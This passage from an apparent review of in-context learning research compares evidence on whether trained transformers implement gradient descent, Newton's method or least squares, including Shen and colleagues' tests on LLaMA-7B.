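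It can be hard to tell which solution a small network has learned. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes the least-squares line directly, using layer normalization for the division. Some training runs appeared to find this solution, but at least one may not have used the division, so different runs may solve the task in different ways. A related paper, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), found that four gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.5 had about the same error as a trained two-layer transformer. But the known construction for that input format needs three layers for two steps, which the paper gives as a reason to doubt that the trained network takes four.

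This argument depends on a particular construction, and a smaller one might exist that would weaken it. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that two layers of linear attention are enough for one Newton step of matrix inversion. A network's size can rule out some algorithms, but it rarely rules out all but one.

### Language models trained on text

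All these transformers were trained on regression prompts. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, ask whether the result carries over to language models, which learn from ordinary text. They distinguish the claim that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent, which is all the construction supports, from the stronger claim that this holds for any model pretrained on text.

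One of their arguments compares weights. At LLaMA-7B's dimensions, the construction would need key and query matrices in which over 99.99% of the entries are zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. But weight symmetries don't preserve sparsity. Multiplying both constructed matrices by the same rotation leaves the attention scores unchanged and can reduce the share of zeros to 50%, so the lack of zeros is weak evidence against gradient descent.

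Their argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever their order, while a language model's output changes when the examples in its prompt are rearranged. On a news-classification task with eight examples in ten orders, LLaMA-7B was more sensitive to order than gradient descent or two variants that process examples in sequence. This sensitivity rules out exact equivalence with any method whose result doesn't depend on order, including Newton's method and least squares.

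Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the examples and compared its output probabilities with those of the original model when the same examples were in the prompt. The two sets of outputs differed clearly in accuracy and in which words were most likely. However, fine-tuning changes the model's own weights, whereas von Oswald and colleagues propose gradient descent on a small implicit model inside the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by training only one layer's value matrix, but acknowledge that they couldn't search all possible sub-models. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

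### Which disagreements have the same source

The evidence fits both gradient descent and Newton's method, among other algorithms, which is why their roles are disputed. The dispute over matrix multiplication and cosets in permutation networks arose for the same reason. Regression has the advantage that its algorithms improve an answer step by step, so outputs from intermediate layers can rule out the slow ones. Whether to use the name GD++ or EAGLE depends on the level of description, as does whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm.

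The dispute over language models arises instead because Von Oswald and colleagues and Shen and colleagues studied different networks trained in different ways. Both sets of measurements can be right, and more data from regression transformers wouldn't settle what LLaMA does.

Of the cases here, only the single linear layer shows such complete agreement between theory and trained weights, and even there it remains open what to call the algorithm. The formula η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x) is one gradient step, but it is also kernel smoothing, which predicts y by adding up the examples' y values, each weighted by how similar its xᵢ is to x. Von Oswald and colleagues point out this equivalence but prefer the gradient-descent description because it extends to several layers, where each layer updates the targets for the next.
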